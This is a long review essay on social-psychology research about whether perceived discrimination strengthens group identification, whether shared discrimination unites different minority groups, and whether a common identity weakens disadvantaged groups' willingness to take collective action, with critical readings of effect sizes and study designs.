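*Discrimination and Ethnic–Racial Identity* followed 181 Mexican-origin adolescent mothers, whose average age at the start was nearly 17, through six surveys. *Within-Person Fluctuations in Ethnic–Racial Affect and Discrimination-Based Stress* reports that when these young women experienced more discrimination than usual, they felt less positive about their ethnic group a year later and were less clear about what it meant to them. The rejection-identification model predicts the opposite, that discrimination strengthens attachment to the group.

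Within-person analysis also cannot establish that discrimination causes identification, because other things may change at the same time. A student who moves to a mostly white school, for example, may meet more prejudice and also lose touch with Mexican American friends. A more serious problem is that the method removes the effects of anything that stays constant. If years of discrimination in childhood made Lucía a strong identifier, that effect is part of her usual score of 8 and disappears from the analysis. The rejection-identification model is mainly about this kind of lasting prejudice, and the method may miss its effects because it only measures what happens when discrimination rises or falls.

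Karataş and colleagues surveyed 280 ethnic minority adolescents in northeastern Italy, most of them born there, three times over 13 weeks. They measured negative feelings about one's ethnic group, whereas most earlier studies had measured positive feelings. Adolescents who reported more discrimination by their peers later felt worse about their group (a standardized effect of .14), and those who felt worse later reported more discrimination (.12 to .13). The researchers used an ordinary cross-lagged analysis, so lasting differences between the students may account for part of these associations.

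These studies suggest that discrimination can make a group more important to people while making them feel worse about it. But in *Group devaluation and group identification*, the experiments raised people's satisfaction with their group more than its importance to them. People may defend their group when they first learn that others look down on it, but find this harder after months of insults. Age could also matter, since a 14-year-old usually has less choice than an adult about who she spends her days with.

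### Whether the treatment seems fair

Branscombe and colleagues limited their main claims to prejudice that its targets see as illegitimate. Later research supports this limit. Nguyen and colleagues cite experimental work by Jetten, Schmitt and Branscombe (*Rebels without a Cause*, 2013), which found that people became less committed to their group when they thought the discrimination against it was legitimate.

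This condition matters a good deal for stigmas that people think they could avoid. Many people, including many who are overweight, think weight is a matter of willpower. The overweight women whom an attractive man turned down, for example, thought the rejection was fair. A woman who thinks this way has little reason to seek comfort among other overweight people, and may prefer to leave the group. *Perceived legitimacy of weight-based discrimination*, a 2022 article by Jetten and several co-authors, addresses this question (listed in Exaly's *Jolanda Jetten publications by year*).

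Perceived legitimacy could also explain why discrimination sometimes appears to have no effect on identification. If half the members of a group think the treatment is unfair and identify more with the group, while the other half accept it and identify less, the average can stay the same. Hardly any of the panel studies above seem to have analyzed these members separately. But identification may also affect perceived legitimacy, because people who are proud of their group have more reason to reject a low opinion of it.

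### Who discriminates

*Who wants to silence us?*, a 2022 article on people who believe in conspiracy theories, found that perceived discrimination strengthened their identification as "conspiracy theorists" when it came from powerholders, but not when it came from the general public. This fits Branscombe and colleagues' argument that rejection by the powerful matters more. But conspiracy theorists are an unusual case, because they already suspect that powerful people are hiding something, and an attempt to silence them confirms that suspicion. Government discrimination against an ethnic minority does not usually confirm the minority's beliefs in this way.

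Among adolescents, the effect of discrimination on identity may depend on whether it comes from peers or adults. Del Toro, Hughes and Way (2021) surveyed 387 adolescents three times, starting when they were 11 or 12, for *Inter-Relations Between Ethnic-Racial Discrimination and Ethnic-Racial Identity*. Those who experienced more discrimination from peers had less commitment to their ethnic-racial identity and lower private regard a year later. Discrimination from adults outside school predicted neither. Discrimination from either source predicted later exploration of that identity, and exploration also predicted later discrimination.

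Karataş and colleagues cite another longitudinal study, by Stein and others, in which peer discrimination weakened the positive ethnic identity of Mexican-origin youth. Adolescents care a great deal about being accepted by their peers. A boy whom a shopkeeper follows around can complain to his friends, but if his friends make jokes about his ethnicity, he may have nobody to complain to. He may then begin to wish he belonged to another group.

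The rejection-identification model could explain this if people turn to their own group only when it can offer them acceptance. A student who is the only Moroccan in his class has no Moroccan classmates to turn to. The model should also apply best to people who have no other group to rely on. Karataş and colleagues describe some evidence for this from a study by Fuller-Rowell and others, which supported the model for ethnic identity commitment among college students who felt little orientation toward the nation. Umaña-Taylor and Guimond found support for the model when they looked at positive ethnic feelings, but only among male adolescents. The model's argument about the need to belong doesn't obviously explain why it would work for boys and not for girls.

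### Personal and group discrimination

Branscombe and colleagues expect people to turn to their group because they believe prejudice against it is widespread. So it should matter whether people think their whole group faces discrimination, not only whether they have faced it themselves. In *Perceived group and personal discrimination*, Bourguignon, Seron and colleagues (2006) asked about the two separately in surveys of 269 African immigrants in Belgium and 178 women. For example, they asked the immigrants whether others sometimes left them out because they were African (personal discrimination) and whether Africans faced more obstacles than native Belgians (group discrimination).

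Personal discrimination correlated with identification at .18 among the immigrants and .20 among the women. For group discrimination, the correlations were .08 and .09, too small to distinguish from zero, and they shrank to almost nothing when the researchers held personal discrimination constant. A person who believes that Africans face prejudice but has not faced much herself therefore seems no more attached to other Africans than someone who sees little prejudice.

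This resembles the 1999 results for African Americans, but it conflicts with the study of female students, whose pride in being women was more closely related to belief in male privilege than to their own experience of sexism. It also surprised Bourguignon and colleagues, because research on relative deprivation, the feeling of being worse off than one ought to be, usually finds that group disadvantages affect people's responses as group members more than personal ones do. All these surveys questioned people only once, so none shows what caused what.

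With identification held constant, people who reported more personal discrimination had lower self-esteem (-.20 among the immigrants and -.18 among the women), while people who saw more discrimination against their group had higher self-esteem (.20 in both samples). Identification offset the harm from personal discrimination by only about .03. Knowing that others were in the same position may have helped more than feeling attached to them. People may also have compared themselves with worse-off members of their group and felt lucky.

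The 2015 experiment with unemployed people suggests that this comfort depends on having some hope for oneself. When the photograph's caption gave no information about jobs, participants who perceived more discrimination against unemployed people had higher self-esteem, as in the earlier surveys. The link disappeared when participants read that most people in the photograph had found work, and it reversed when they read that most had not.

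### Refugees

Most of this research is about citizens, students or people who chose to emigrate, and its results may not apply to refugees. A refugee's own group can endanger her as well as comfort her, for example if her compatriots supported the government that persecuted her. She may also have lost the relatives and friends who made the group important to her.

*Subjective Well-Being Among Unaccompanied Refugee Youth* surveyed young refugees who had arrived without their parents, measuring their well-being, perceived discrimination, and ethnic identity crisis, meaning confusion or conflict about one's ethnic identity. Perceived discrimination and identity crisis tended to rise and fall together, with correlations of .44 and .43 between their changes. These correlations do not show which came first, because the changes took place between the same two surveys. Young people with higher well-being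 later perceived less discrimination and had less of an identity crisis, so poor well-being may contribute to both.

An identity crisis is different from weak identification, because someone who is unsure what being Afghan means to him may think about it constantly. But if discrimination leaves young refugees more confused about their group, it is less likely to give them the security that the rejection-identification model predicts. Nguyen and colleagues also cite a 2017 study by Bobowik and others that found support for the rejection-disidentification model among refugees in the Netherlands.

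### How large the effect is

Emmer and colleagues combined dozens of experiments to estimate how much discrimination harms mental health. No similar estimate seems to exist for its effect on identification, so we have to rely on individual studies. The correlations range from about zero among the Asian Americans in Nguyen and colleagues' survey to around .5 among Latino students in research by Major and others. Bourguignon and colleagues found correlations of about .2 among immigrants and women. If identification also makes people perceive more discrimination, these figures exaggerate how much discrimination strengthens identification.

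The average causal effect on overall identification is therefore probably small. A reasonable guess is that perceiving one standard deviation more discrimination raises identification by between zero and .2 standard deviations on average, but lowers it in some groups, especially in how people feel about their group. The clearest support for the model comes from studies of people with piercings and international students, whose groups have little shared history. The results are much less consistent for long-established ethnic minorities, the groups the model was originally developed to explain.

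Researchers cannot expose randomly chosen people to years of discrimination, but they can try to reduce discrimination in randomly chosen places. They could introduce a program against ethnic bullying in some schools, make other schools wait, and follow the minority students in both groups for several years. If discrimination strengthens identification, minority students in the program schools should come to identify less with their group than those in the other schools, or at least see their group membership as less important. Some of the Italian adolescents took an eight-week course that taught them about their heritage. The anti-bullying program should leave this out, because it could change students' identification directly.

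Such a study would have to be large. If the program lowered perceived discrimination by half a standard deviation, and the true effect on identification were .2, students in the two conditions would differ in identification by .1 standard deviations. Researchers would need about 1,570 minority students in each condition for an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. They would need even more because students at the same school tend to resemble each other. They would also need to include several ethnic groups and measure importance, feelings and ties separately.

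New laws offer a less controlled alternative. *A Longitudinal Mediation Analysis of the Interrelations among Exclusionary Immigration Policy* deals with the ethnic identity and self-esteem of Latino early adolescents. Researchers could compare such adolescents before and after a state passes an exclusionary immigration law, both in that state and in similar states that do not pass one. A law is closer than an insult or a news article to the lasting, official rejection that Branscombe and colleagues had in mind. But it may also provoke protests and campaigns that bring people together, and these could strengthen their identification even if the rejection alone would not.

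## Whether shared discrimination unites different groups

An exclusionary immigration law affects people from dozens of countries, who may or may not come to see one another as allies. The rejection-identification model explains how rejection could bring members of one group closer together. That group can be new and mixed, like the international students who identified more with each other when they felt rejected by their host university. But a university puts all its foreign students in one category, while Black Americans, Latinos, women and gay people have separate names, histories and organizations. It is less obvious that discrimination would draw these groups together.

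Craig and Richeson (2012), in *Coalition or Derogation?*, derive two opposite predictions from social identity theory. When discrimination threatens their group's standing, people may try to restore it by looking down on other groups. But discrimination may also lead them to think of themselves as one of several mistreated minorities. According to the common in-group identity model, they will then feel warmer toward the other minorities, because they now see them as part of a larger in-group.

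### Reminders of racism

Craig and Richeson tested these predictions in four experiments. In the first, 32 Asian American women read a news article about either left-handedness or widespread discrimination against Asian Americans. They then chose from seven pairs of circles, each overlapping to a different degree, the pair that best showed how similar Black and Asian people are. Those who had read about discrimination chose pairs with more overlap (4.25 against 3.25 on a scale from 1 to 7, a difference of 0.73 standard deviations). They also agreed less with negative statements about Black people, such as that many lack self-respect (3.52 against 3.91). The article discussed only discrimination against Asians, so the women must have made the connection to Black people themselves.

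The next two experiments used the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair faces with good and bad words. Among 36 Asian Americans, those who had read about anti-Asian discrimination showed 0.84 standard deviations less bias in favor of white over Black faces. Among another 27 Asian Americans, a chart that mentioned such discrimination reduced bias in favor of Asian over Black faces by 0.83 standard deviations. In the last experiment, 25 Latinos read about either left-handedness or discrimination against Latinos. Those who read about discrimination felt more similar to Black people (by 0.99 standard deviations), rated them as more competent (by 1.16) and agreed less with the negative statements (2.88 against 3.60).

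These effects are large, but experiments this small rarely detect smaller ones. With 16 people in each condition, a difference has to reach about 0.72 standard deviations to be significant. If the true effect were 0.2 standard deviations, such an experiment would detect it less than one time in ten.

The Latino participants' ratings of white people also complicate the result. Those who had read about discrimination rated Black people 0.90 points warmer than the other participants did, but they also rated white people 0.78 points warmer, and neither difference was significant. They rated Black people 1.10 points more competent and white people 0.64 points more competent. Some of these participants may simply have given everyone higher ratings.

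Craig and Richeson also analyzed a national survey of 756 Black and 757 Latino Americans. Black respondents who reported more personal discrimination felt slightly closer to Latinos (a correlation of .12), but Latinos who reported more discrimination felt no closer to Black people (-.02). Believing that one's whole group faced discrimination was almost unrelated to closeness for either group. Yet respondents who saw more discrimination against their own group also saw more against the other (.48 among Black respondents and .40 among Latinos). People can evidently recognize that another group also faces discrimination without feeling close to it.

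### What larger experiments found

In *Taking Stock of Solidarity between People of Color*, Pérez, Vicuña and Ramos (2023) combined five online experiments with 3,252 participants. They argue that American stereotypes rank minorities by how foreign and how inferior they seem. Asian Americans and Latinos are both stereotyped as foreign, while Black Americans and Latinos are both stereotyped as inferior. They therefore predict that people will feel more solidarity with another minority when they learn that it faces the same kind of discrimination as their own.

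Participants read a short article about either giant tortoises or discrimination against another minority. In one version, Latinos read that Americans still treat many Black people as second-class citizens and that many Latinos are in a similar position. Participants then said how much solidarity they felt with people of color, an American term for Black, Latino, Asian and other nonwhite people. They also rated policies that would affect the group in the article, such as harsher penalties for hate crimes against Black people or more border patrol agents. The table shows how much the articles about discrimination raised solidarity and support for the other group, in standard deviations.

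| Participants | Group in the article | Shared stereotype | Solidarity | Policy support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 557 Asian Americans | Latinos | Foreign | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| 542 Latinos | Asian Americans | Foreign | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| 424 Middle Eastern and North African people | Latinos | Foreign | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 804 Black Americans | Latinos | Inferior | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 818 Latinos | Black Americans | Inferior | 0.13 | 0.21 |
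| Pooled | | | 0.175 | 0.153 |

The pooled effects are much smaller than those in Craig and Richeson's experiments, but much more trustworthy because they come from so many participants. An effect of 0.153 is equivalent to raising support for a policy from 50 to 56 percent.

Pérez and colleagues conclude that the articles increased solidarity, which then increased support for the policies. They describe the second step as large (0.79), but they calculated it from a correlation of .37 between two attitudes that participants reported in the same session. Multiplying the effect on solidarity (.175) by that correlation gives about .06 standard deviations. Solidarity would then account for less than half of the rise in support. Among Latinos who read about Asian Americans, solidarity increased but support for policies that help Asian Americans hardly changed.

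Similarity may not be the cause either. Only 5 of the 246 words in the article about Black people concerned Latinos, and the rest described what Black people go through. Latino readers may have supported harsher penalties for hate crimes out of sympathy, without thinking about their own group. To rule this out, the researchers would have had to give some participants the same article without those words.

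### When discrimination divides

Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that more than 30 years of research has most often found indifference or conflict between minority groups. Some of this conflict is about jobs and other scarce resources, but a reminder of discrimination can also make people more hostile to another stigmatized group.

*Do unto others as others have done unto you?* (Craig, DeHart and colleagues, 2012) found in three studies that reminding white women of sexism increased their bias in favor of white people over Black and Latino people. *Solidarity Through Shared Disadvantage* (Cortland, Craig and colleagues, 2017) found the same pattern among 105 white women at Ohio State University. Those who read about sexism scored 3.63 on a seven-point scale of anti-Black attitudes, while those who read about left-handedness scored 3.21, a difference of 0.39 standard deviations.

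Reminders of racism can also worsen attitudes to gay people. In an experiment for *Discrimination divides across identity dimensions* (Craig and Richeson, 2014), straight Black and Latino participants who read about discrimination against their own racial group expressed more negative attitudes toward gay men and lesbians than those who read about something else. They also expressed less support for gay rights, such as the right to adopt. According to Pacific Standard's *Standing Up for My Group by Kicking Yours*, two large surveys also found that Black, Asian and Latino Americans were less likely to support gay equality if they thought their ethnic group suffered discrimination. Craig and Richeson suggested that personal experiences of discrimination may create more sympathy for other groups than a general sense that one's race has been wronged. This would fit the earlier survey, in which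 Black respondents felt closer to Latinos if they had faced discrimination themselves, but not if they only perceived more of it against Black people.

People may also respond to an insult by looking down on a group of still lower status. In an experiment by Cadinu and Reggiori that Craig and Richeson describe, clinical psychologists read that medical doctors had either a good or a bad opinion of their profession. Psychologists who read the bad opinion rated doctors no differently from those who read the good one, but they rated social workers, who had not criticized them, as less professional. The psychologists may have found it hard to dispute the doctors' standing and easier to remind themselves that another profession ranked below their own.

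Groups can also compete over which of them has suffered most, partly because public sympathy, memorials and compensation are limited. Psychologists call this competitive victimhood. A descendant of enslaved people may feel that comparing slavery with another group's hardships makes it seem less terrible than it was. The supplementary materials to *Solidarity Between People of Color* contain an article that could encourage this feeling. It said that slavery and its aftermath are very hard to compare with the exclusion of Latinos, and that other people of color do not face the same treatment as Black Americans. In two experiments with a total of 2,692 Black adults, the article slightly weakened the link between solidarity with people of color and support for pro-Latino policies, but the change was not significant in either experiment alone. This tests competitive victimhood only indirectly,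 because the article stressed that Black people's suffering was different and did not directly invite readers to argue about whose was worse.

### Whether similarity decides the outcome

A reminder of racism brings Asian Americans closer to Black people but turns Black people against gay people. According to Craig and Richeson, the outcome depends on whether people see the two stigmas as the same kind of thing. Asian, Latino and Black Americans all face discrimination because of race, and "racial minority" is a familiar name for what they have in common, while there is no such name for what a straight Black man shares with a gay white man.

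If perceived similarity is what matters, pointing it out should help unite groups even when their stigmas are of different kinds. Cortland and colleagues tested this with straight Black participants before same-sex marriage was legal throughout the United States. In one experiment with 47 participants, they told some that the issue was "exactly like" what happened to Black Americans during the civil rights movement, and told others only that it was a gay rights issue. The first group supported same-sex marriage more (5.74 against 4.82 on a seven-point scale), but the difference of 0.57 standard deviations was not quite significant. In another experiment, with 35 participants, the researchers changed only the label. Support averaged 6.01 when they called same-sex marriage a "civil rights issue" and 4.13 when they called it a "gay rights issue", a difference of 1.12 standard deviations.

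These results are some evidence against competitive victimhood, because a claim that another group's struggle is "exactly like" one's own should provoke anyone inclined to compete. But the label "civil rights" may make a cause sound more legitimate to people of any race. The researchers tested only Black participants, so they could not tell whether participants' memory of their own group's struggle explained the results.

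Cortland and colleagues then ran experiments with Asian American students. In one, 63 students read about either lupus, a disease more common among Asian Americans, or the old laws against interracial marriage. One version of the marriage article drew an explicit parallel with same-sex marriage, and the other left it unstated. Students who read either version had more positive attitudes toward gay men and lesbians than those who read about lupus, by 0.59 to 0.78 standard deviations, although some of these differences were not significant. In another experiment, 102 students read about either lupus or racial discrimination in housing, jobs and marriage, described in language that echoed disputes over gay rights. Those who read about discrimination felt more similar to gay people (by 0.43 standard deviations), had more positive attitudes toward them (0.48 for lesbians and 0.50 for gay men)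 and were more supportive of their rights (0.41).

Across the four experiments, the average effect was 0.64 standard deviations, or a correlation of .31. But in both experiments with Asian Americans, the researchers excluded a few participants who gave extreme answers, and the effects on attitudes to gay people were not significant with those participants included. Average attitudes were already close to the top of the scale, so the excluded participants were probably the ones most hostile to gay people, whom such a message would most need to reach.

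The results are also hard to reconcile with the 2014 experiment, in which reading about racism made Black and Latino participants more negative toward gay people. The subtler marriage article was also about racism. When Cortland and colleagues asked readers about its purpose, none mentioned gay people, yet these readers became more positive toward them. Either a parallel that readers do not mention can reverse the effect of reading about racism, or one of the results is unreliable. An article about racism with no parallel to gay rights would have been a better comparison than one about lupus.

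The last of Cortland and colleagues' experiments is the best test, because it varied similarity and discrimination separately. Before reading about sexism or left-handedness, 188 white women either listed similarities between pictures of landscapes or described the pictures. The article about sexism increased anti-Black bias among the women who described the pictures (the 105 mentioned above), but not among those who listed similarities. Women who listed similarities and then read about sexism averaged 3.12 on the scale of anti-Black attitudes, close to the 3.21 of women who described the pictures and read about left-handedness. So looking for similarities prevented the increase in bias but did not make the women warmer toward Black people than they would otherwise have been.

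Craig and Richeson's own experiments give mixed support to the idea that perceived similarity is responsible. Perceived similarity statistically explained the more positive attitudes in the questionnaires, but not the lower bias in the one Implicit Association Test for which they had measured it. Cortland and colleagues' survey data fit the reverse explanation equally well, that warmer attitudes lead people to see more similarity. People may well look for things in common with a group they already like.

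In the experiments that found division, the participants also belonged to a majority group, since the Black participants were straight and the women were white. They could respond to discrimination by taking comfort in the higher status they still had. Asian Americans and Latinos were less able to do this when judging Black people, because they are racial minorities too. Researchers could separate the two explanations by reminding Asian American women of sexism and then measuring their attitudes toward Black people. These attitudes should become more negative if the kind of stigma matters most, but not if people are taking comfort in belonging to the majority.

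A survey that Craig and Richeson analyzed comes close to this comparison. Among about 2,050 Latinos who had experienced unfair treatment, those who blamed it on race or ethnicity were more likely than those who blamed sex, age or something else to think that Latinos' success depended on Black Americans' success. All of them belonged to a racial minority, so the difference supports the view that the kind of stigma matters. But the correlation was only .075, and it fell to .056 when the researchers controlled for age, sex, education and birthplace.

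It is also unclear what counts as the same kind of stigma. In Cadinu and Reggiori's study, psychologists distanced themselves from social workers, even though both professions have lower status than medicine. Cortland and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which Turkish and Moroccan people, both mainly Muslim minorities, liked each other's group better than they liked Surinamese or Antillean people. All four groups are ethnic minorities, but religion seems to have mattered more than shared minority status. If researchers can decide which similarity was important after seeing the results, the explanation can fit almost any outcome.

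People may also support another group for practical reasons. *We stand in solidarity with you (if it helps our ingroup)* builds on research showing that people tend to assume someone who dislikes one stigmatized group probably dislikes others. A Muslim woman who thinks most homophobes are also hostile to Muslims has a reason to oppose homophobia, even if she sees little resemblance between her life and a gay man's.

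### Identifying as a person of color

Minorities may not need shared stigma to feel solidarity with each other. Bu (2026), in *Superordinate Identities and Minority Solidarity*, points out that reminders of shared values, or of different minorities' contributions to American culture, can also increase solidarity. A shared identity may therefore matter more than discrimination. Members of American minorities have at least two shared identities available. They can think of themselves as people of color, which excludes white people, or as Americans, which includes them.

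Bu compared the two identities in two panel studies. The first surveyed 988 Asian Americans up to three times between November 2020 and early January 2021, and 651 of them took part in the third survey. The second used data from 658 Black and 272 Latino Americans, whom the polling company YouGov surveyed three times around the 2020 presidential election. Respondents said how important each identity was to them and gave their opinions on policies that affect minorities.

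Asian Americans who identified more strongly as people of color were more supportive of immigration (a correlation of .45), criminal justice reform (.30) and affirmative action (.47). Those who identified more strongly as American were less supportive of all three (-.23, -.19 and -.12). The pattern was similar among Latinos. Their support for Black Lives Matter and the protests after George Floyd's death correlated at .48 with identifying as a person of color and at -.39 with identifying as American. Black respondents who identified more strongly as people of color were also more supportive of immigration (.27), but their identification as American correlated with less support on only one of the three measures.

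Political ideology could explain some of these correlations. A liberal Asian American may be more likely both to call herself a person of color and to support affirmative action, without one causing the other. Among Black respondents, identifying as a person of color correlated so strongly with identifying as Black (.83 to .88) that we can learn little from their answers about what the broader identity adds.

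Bu also used within-person analysis to test whether people's attitudes changed after they identified more strongly than usual. Stronger identification as a person of color predicted more support for a policy in three of nine tests. Two of the three policies concerned the respondents' own group (Black Lives Matter for Black respondents and an end to criminal penalties for illegal border crossing for Latinos). The third, affirmative action among Asian Americans, was the only one mainly associated with other minorities. Changes in American identification did not predict later attitudes in any test.

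These studies could have missed slower changes, because each lasted less than two months and most respondents' identities hardly changed. More than half of the Latinos had dropped out by the third survey. *Testing the stability and temporal order of People of Color Identity*, by Engelhardt, Pérez and colleagues, offers more support for the idea that identity comes first. In that panel of Asian, Black, Latino and multiracial adults, both identity and solidarity were fairly stable, but identity played the leading role in shifts in solidarity. The Latinos who read about Asian Americans showed, however, that people can feel more solidarity without changing their minds about a policy.

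### From warmer attitudes to alliances

People in an alliance give time, money or votes to each other's causes, and they have to keep doing so when their interests conflict. Affirmative action tests whether Asian Americans will do this, because its opponents have often portrayed it as helping other minorities at Asian Americans' expense. An Asian American student who feels close to Black people may still oppose affirmative action if she thinks it will keep her out of Harvard.

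The experiments measured attitudes soon after participants read a single message and did not test whether the change lasted. In ordinary politics, people hear many messages about other minorities, including some intended to divide minority groups. *Solidarity Between People of Color Has Dynamic, Partisan Roots* (Engelhardt, Pérez and colleagues, 2026) draws on panel surveys during and after the 2024 presidential contest. If solidarity depends partly on party loyalty, as the title indicates, it may weaken when members of a minority change parties.

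Voting is more consequential than answering a survey. Before the 2024 election, Pérez argued in the Chicago Defender article *Black voters, Latino voters and other voters of color show solidarity at the ballot box* that communities of color tend to vote for candidates who support remedies for racial injustice against all groups. But a Black voter may choose a candidate for their position on policing, and a Latino voter may choose the same candidate for their position on wages, without either voter caring about the other's problems.

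The Russell Sage Foundation's summary of *Political Solidarity and Political Action Among People of Color*, a research project led by Pérez, still leaves open how far solidarity leads to political action and whether people of color can build coalitions. Past events do not settle these questions either. Cortland and colleagues mention John Lewis, a Black congressman who had fought for civil rights and later supported same-sex marriage for the same reasons, and the 1992 violence between Black and Korean Americans in Los Angeles. Lewis stood up for people with a different kind of stigma, while in Los Angeles two racial minorities fought each other, so neither case fits the pattern we would expect from Craig and Richeson's explanation.

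## Whether a shared identity weakens demands for change

Black, Latino and Asian Americans have less reason to compare themselves with white Americans if they think of themselves simply as Americans than if they think of themselves as people of color. Supporters of the common in-group identity model see this as an advantage, because people who no longer see two groups have less reason to favor one of them. Critics answer that members of a disadvantaged group protest because they think another group unfairly has more. A shared identity may weaken that belief without making wages, schools or prisons any fairer.

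The psychologists who built the model are among its critics. In *Included but invisible*, Dovidio, Gaertner and colleagues argue that policies stressing what groups have in common may hold back efforts against inequality, either unintentionally or strategically. For example, a manager who answers a complaint about unequal pay with "we're all one team here" may mean it or just want the complaint to go away, but the pay is equally unfair in both cases.

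### Reminders of being American

*Understanding how common ingroup identity undermines collective action among disadvantaged-group members* (Ufkes, Calcagno and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments that tested the critics' claim with Black and Latino participants. The researchers reminded some participants of their shared identity as Americans and others of their separate ethnic or racial identities. Those reminded of their American identity were less willing to take collective action. They were also less angry on their group's behalf and less confident that the group could achieve anything by acting together, and these two differences statistically explained the lower willingness. In the second experiment, they also recognized less inequality between groups in American society, which was part of the explanation.

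A woman who sees less inequality than before has changed her mind about her society, but one who has lost confidence in protest may think society is as unfair as ever. The experiments can't show whether such changes come before the decision not to protest, because Ufkes and colleagues measured anger, confidence and recognition of inequality but didn't change each one separately. Someone who has already decided not to protest may play down her anger to justify the decision.

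When the researchers drew attention to both ethnic and American identity, willingness to act did not fall. Ufkes and colleagues conclude that focusing only on the common identity reduces willingness to act. People may therefore become less willing because they lose sight of their ethnic group, not because they feel American.

An earlier experiment supports the same conclusion. Greenaway, Quinn and Louis (2011), in *Appealing to common humanity increases forgiveness but reduces collective action among victims*, studied 109 members of a group that had suffered historical atrocities. An appeal to common humanity made them more forgiving of the perpetrators and less willing to take collective action, and weaker identification with the victim group accounted for both effects. If the rejection-identification model is right, such an appeal weakens the group identification that mistreatment had strengthened.

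But the finding may not be general. *The effect of common humanity on forgiveness and collective action* (Uluğ, Acar and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with Alevis, a religious minority found mainly in Turkey. The appeal changed neither forgiveness nor willingness to act in any of them. The first experiment is weak evidence, because the appeal failed to make participants think more in terms of common humanity. In the second, participants described their community's norms as humanist and peaceful, so they may not have needed the reminder, but the third experiment tested this explanation and found no support for it. The three experiments had 569 participants, about five times as many as the 2011 experiment, so the earlier result needs further replication. They are weaker evidence against the experiments of Ufkes and colleagues, which were about a nation rather than humanity as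 a whole.

A larger identity may also weaken demands for change more for some kinds of disadvantage than for others. Ufkes, Dovidio and Tel (2015), in *Identity and collective action among European Kurds*, found that Kurds who identified more strongly as Kurdish were more willing to take collective action, while those who identified more strongly as European were less willing. This happened mainly when the researchers had drawn attention to structural disadvantage, the kind that laws and institutions produce. The result is a difficulty for advocates of a larger identity because changing a law usually takes organized pressure, whereas people can sometimes settle an insult between themselves.

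A brief reminder of a shared identity may also have different effects from a lasting attachment to it. In Bu's panel studies, changes in how strongly a person identified as American did not predict later changes in their views on policies that help minorities. When Bu compared Asian Americans with one another, those who identified more strongly as American later supported immigration slightly less (a standardized effect of about -.03), and those who supported immigration more later identified slightly less as American (-.04). Political views may therefore partly shape identity. For example, people who dislike how their country treats immigrants might come to feel less attached to it.

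### Friendly conversation and unequal shares

In *The Irony of Harmony*, Saguy, Tausch and colleagues (2009) tested whether, after friendly contact, a disadvantaged group can accurately predict how the other group will treat it. They assigned students to an advantaged or a disadvantaged group and put the advantaged group in charge of dividing course credits between the two. Before the advantaged group distributed the credits, members of both groups met and discussed either what the groups had in common or how they differed.

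Disadvantaged students who had talked about common ground expected a fairer division than those who had talked about differences. The Association for Psychological Science reports in a summary of the research that the students who discussed common ground had come to like the advantaged group more and paid less attention to the inequality between the groups. But the advantaged students favored their own group after either conversation.

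This result casts doubt on the hope that a sense of common ground will make powerful groups fairer. In the 1997 experiment with posters, merging two groups removed the bias in how much students helped each other. But those groups were equals and helping took little time, whereas in the experiment with course credits, one group controlled something that both wanted. Talking about similarities may also be far from enough to make people feel like one group, so the result doesn't refute Gaertner and Dovidio's model.

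Every student took part in a conversation, so the experiment cannot show whether talking about common ground raised expectations or talking about differences lowered them. But Saguy and colleagues could compare the expectations with the credits students received, and the higher expectations were wrong.

The experiment measured expectations, not willingness to protest. To study how the two are related, Saguy and colleagues surveyed Arab citizens of Israel. Those with more Jewish friends tended to see Jews as fairer, and those who saw Jews as fairer were less supportive of social change. Friendship may have made them less political, but Arab citizens who care little about political change may also find it easier to make Jewish friends.

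### Contact and support for change

Many other researchers have looked for this pattern, which the literature calls the "ironic" effect of contact. *Meta-Analysis of the “Ironic” Effects of Intergroup Contact* (Reimer and Sengupta, 2022) combines 98 studies, with 140 samples and 213,085 members of disadvantaged groups. It examines how contact with an advantaged group relates to perceived injustice, collective action, and support for policies such as affirmative action. For a smaller number of studies, it also separates positive from negative contact, such as unfriendly encounters. The table shows the average correlations.

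| Outcome | Contact overall | Positive contact, with negative contact held constant | Negative contact, with positive contact held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived injustice | -.07 | -.05 | .14 |
| Collective action | -.06 | .00 | .11 |
| Policy support | -.07 | .03 | .04 |

The overall correlations are negative, as the critics predict, but very small. The plausible range for collective action is -.13 to .02, which includes zero. Results varied widely, and Reimer and Sengupta estimate that 25 to 36 percent of studies, depending on the outcome, would find a positive correlation. The link with perceived injustice was stronger (-.13) in studies of adults that measured direct, positive contact such as friendship, which is the kind of contact the critics have in mind.

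Reimer and Sengupta suggest that negative contact may explain the pattern. People who have more friendly encounters with an advantaged group tend to have fewer unpleasant ones (a correlation of -.16). If unpleasant encounters make people more willing to protest, then people with more friendly encounters will tend to be less willing, even if the friendly encounters themselves have no effect. They report that positive contact was no longer associated with any of the three outcomes once they controlled for negative contact.

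Their figures support this explanation less well than that suggests. If negative contact fully explained the link between positive contact and perceived injustice, that link would be only about -.16 × .14, or -.02. The remaining link of -.05 is uncertain, but their analysis gives a 95 percent probability that it is below zero.

The link with positive contact does disappear for collective action and policy support. But only 16 samples for collective action and 7 for policy support measured both kinds of contact, and in these the link was probably close to zero even before controlling for negative contact. Adding the two routes together gives about .00 - (.16 × .11) = -.02 for collective action and .03 - (.16 × .04) = .02 for policy support. These rough calculations from averages suggest that the correlations shrank mainly because Reimer and Sengupta were looking at different studies, and only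 a little because they controlled for negative contact.

Nearly all the evidence is also correlational. Of the 140 samples, 126 came from surveys that questioned people only once, and only two came from experiments. People who protest may avoid making friends in the advantaged group. Wealthier members of a minority may meet more of the majority and also suffer less injustice, in which case their milder view of society would accurately reflect their own lives. Contact can also make inequality easier to see. Reimer and Sengupta cite a study by Poore and others in which Inuit with more exposure to non-indigenous Canadians perceived more discrimination against Inuit than those who lived in relative isolation.

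Contact is also only indirect evidence of a shared identity. A Turkish German may have several close German friends and still think of Turks and Germans as two groups.

Reimer and Sengupta describe a survey by Hässler and colleagues (2020) as the most comprehensive single study of the question. It covered 12,997 people from advantaged and disadvantaged groups in 69 countries. The average correlation between contact and support for social change was -.04 among ethnic minorities and -.09 among sexual and gender minorities. It was .20 among ethnic majorities and .23 among heterosexual people who were not transgender.

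The correlations depended heavily on what kind of support the researchers asked about, ranging from -.28 to .21 among ethnic minorities. Minority members with more contact tended to be less willing to join demonstrations or talk to their own group about injustice, but they were often more willing to work with the advantaged group for justice. Contact may therefore lead some people to prefer working with allies over protesting as a separate group, without making them care less about equality.

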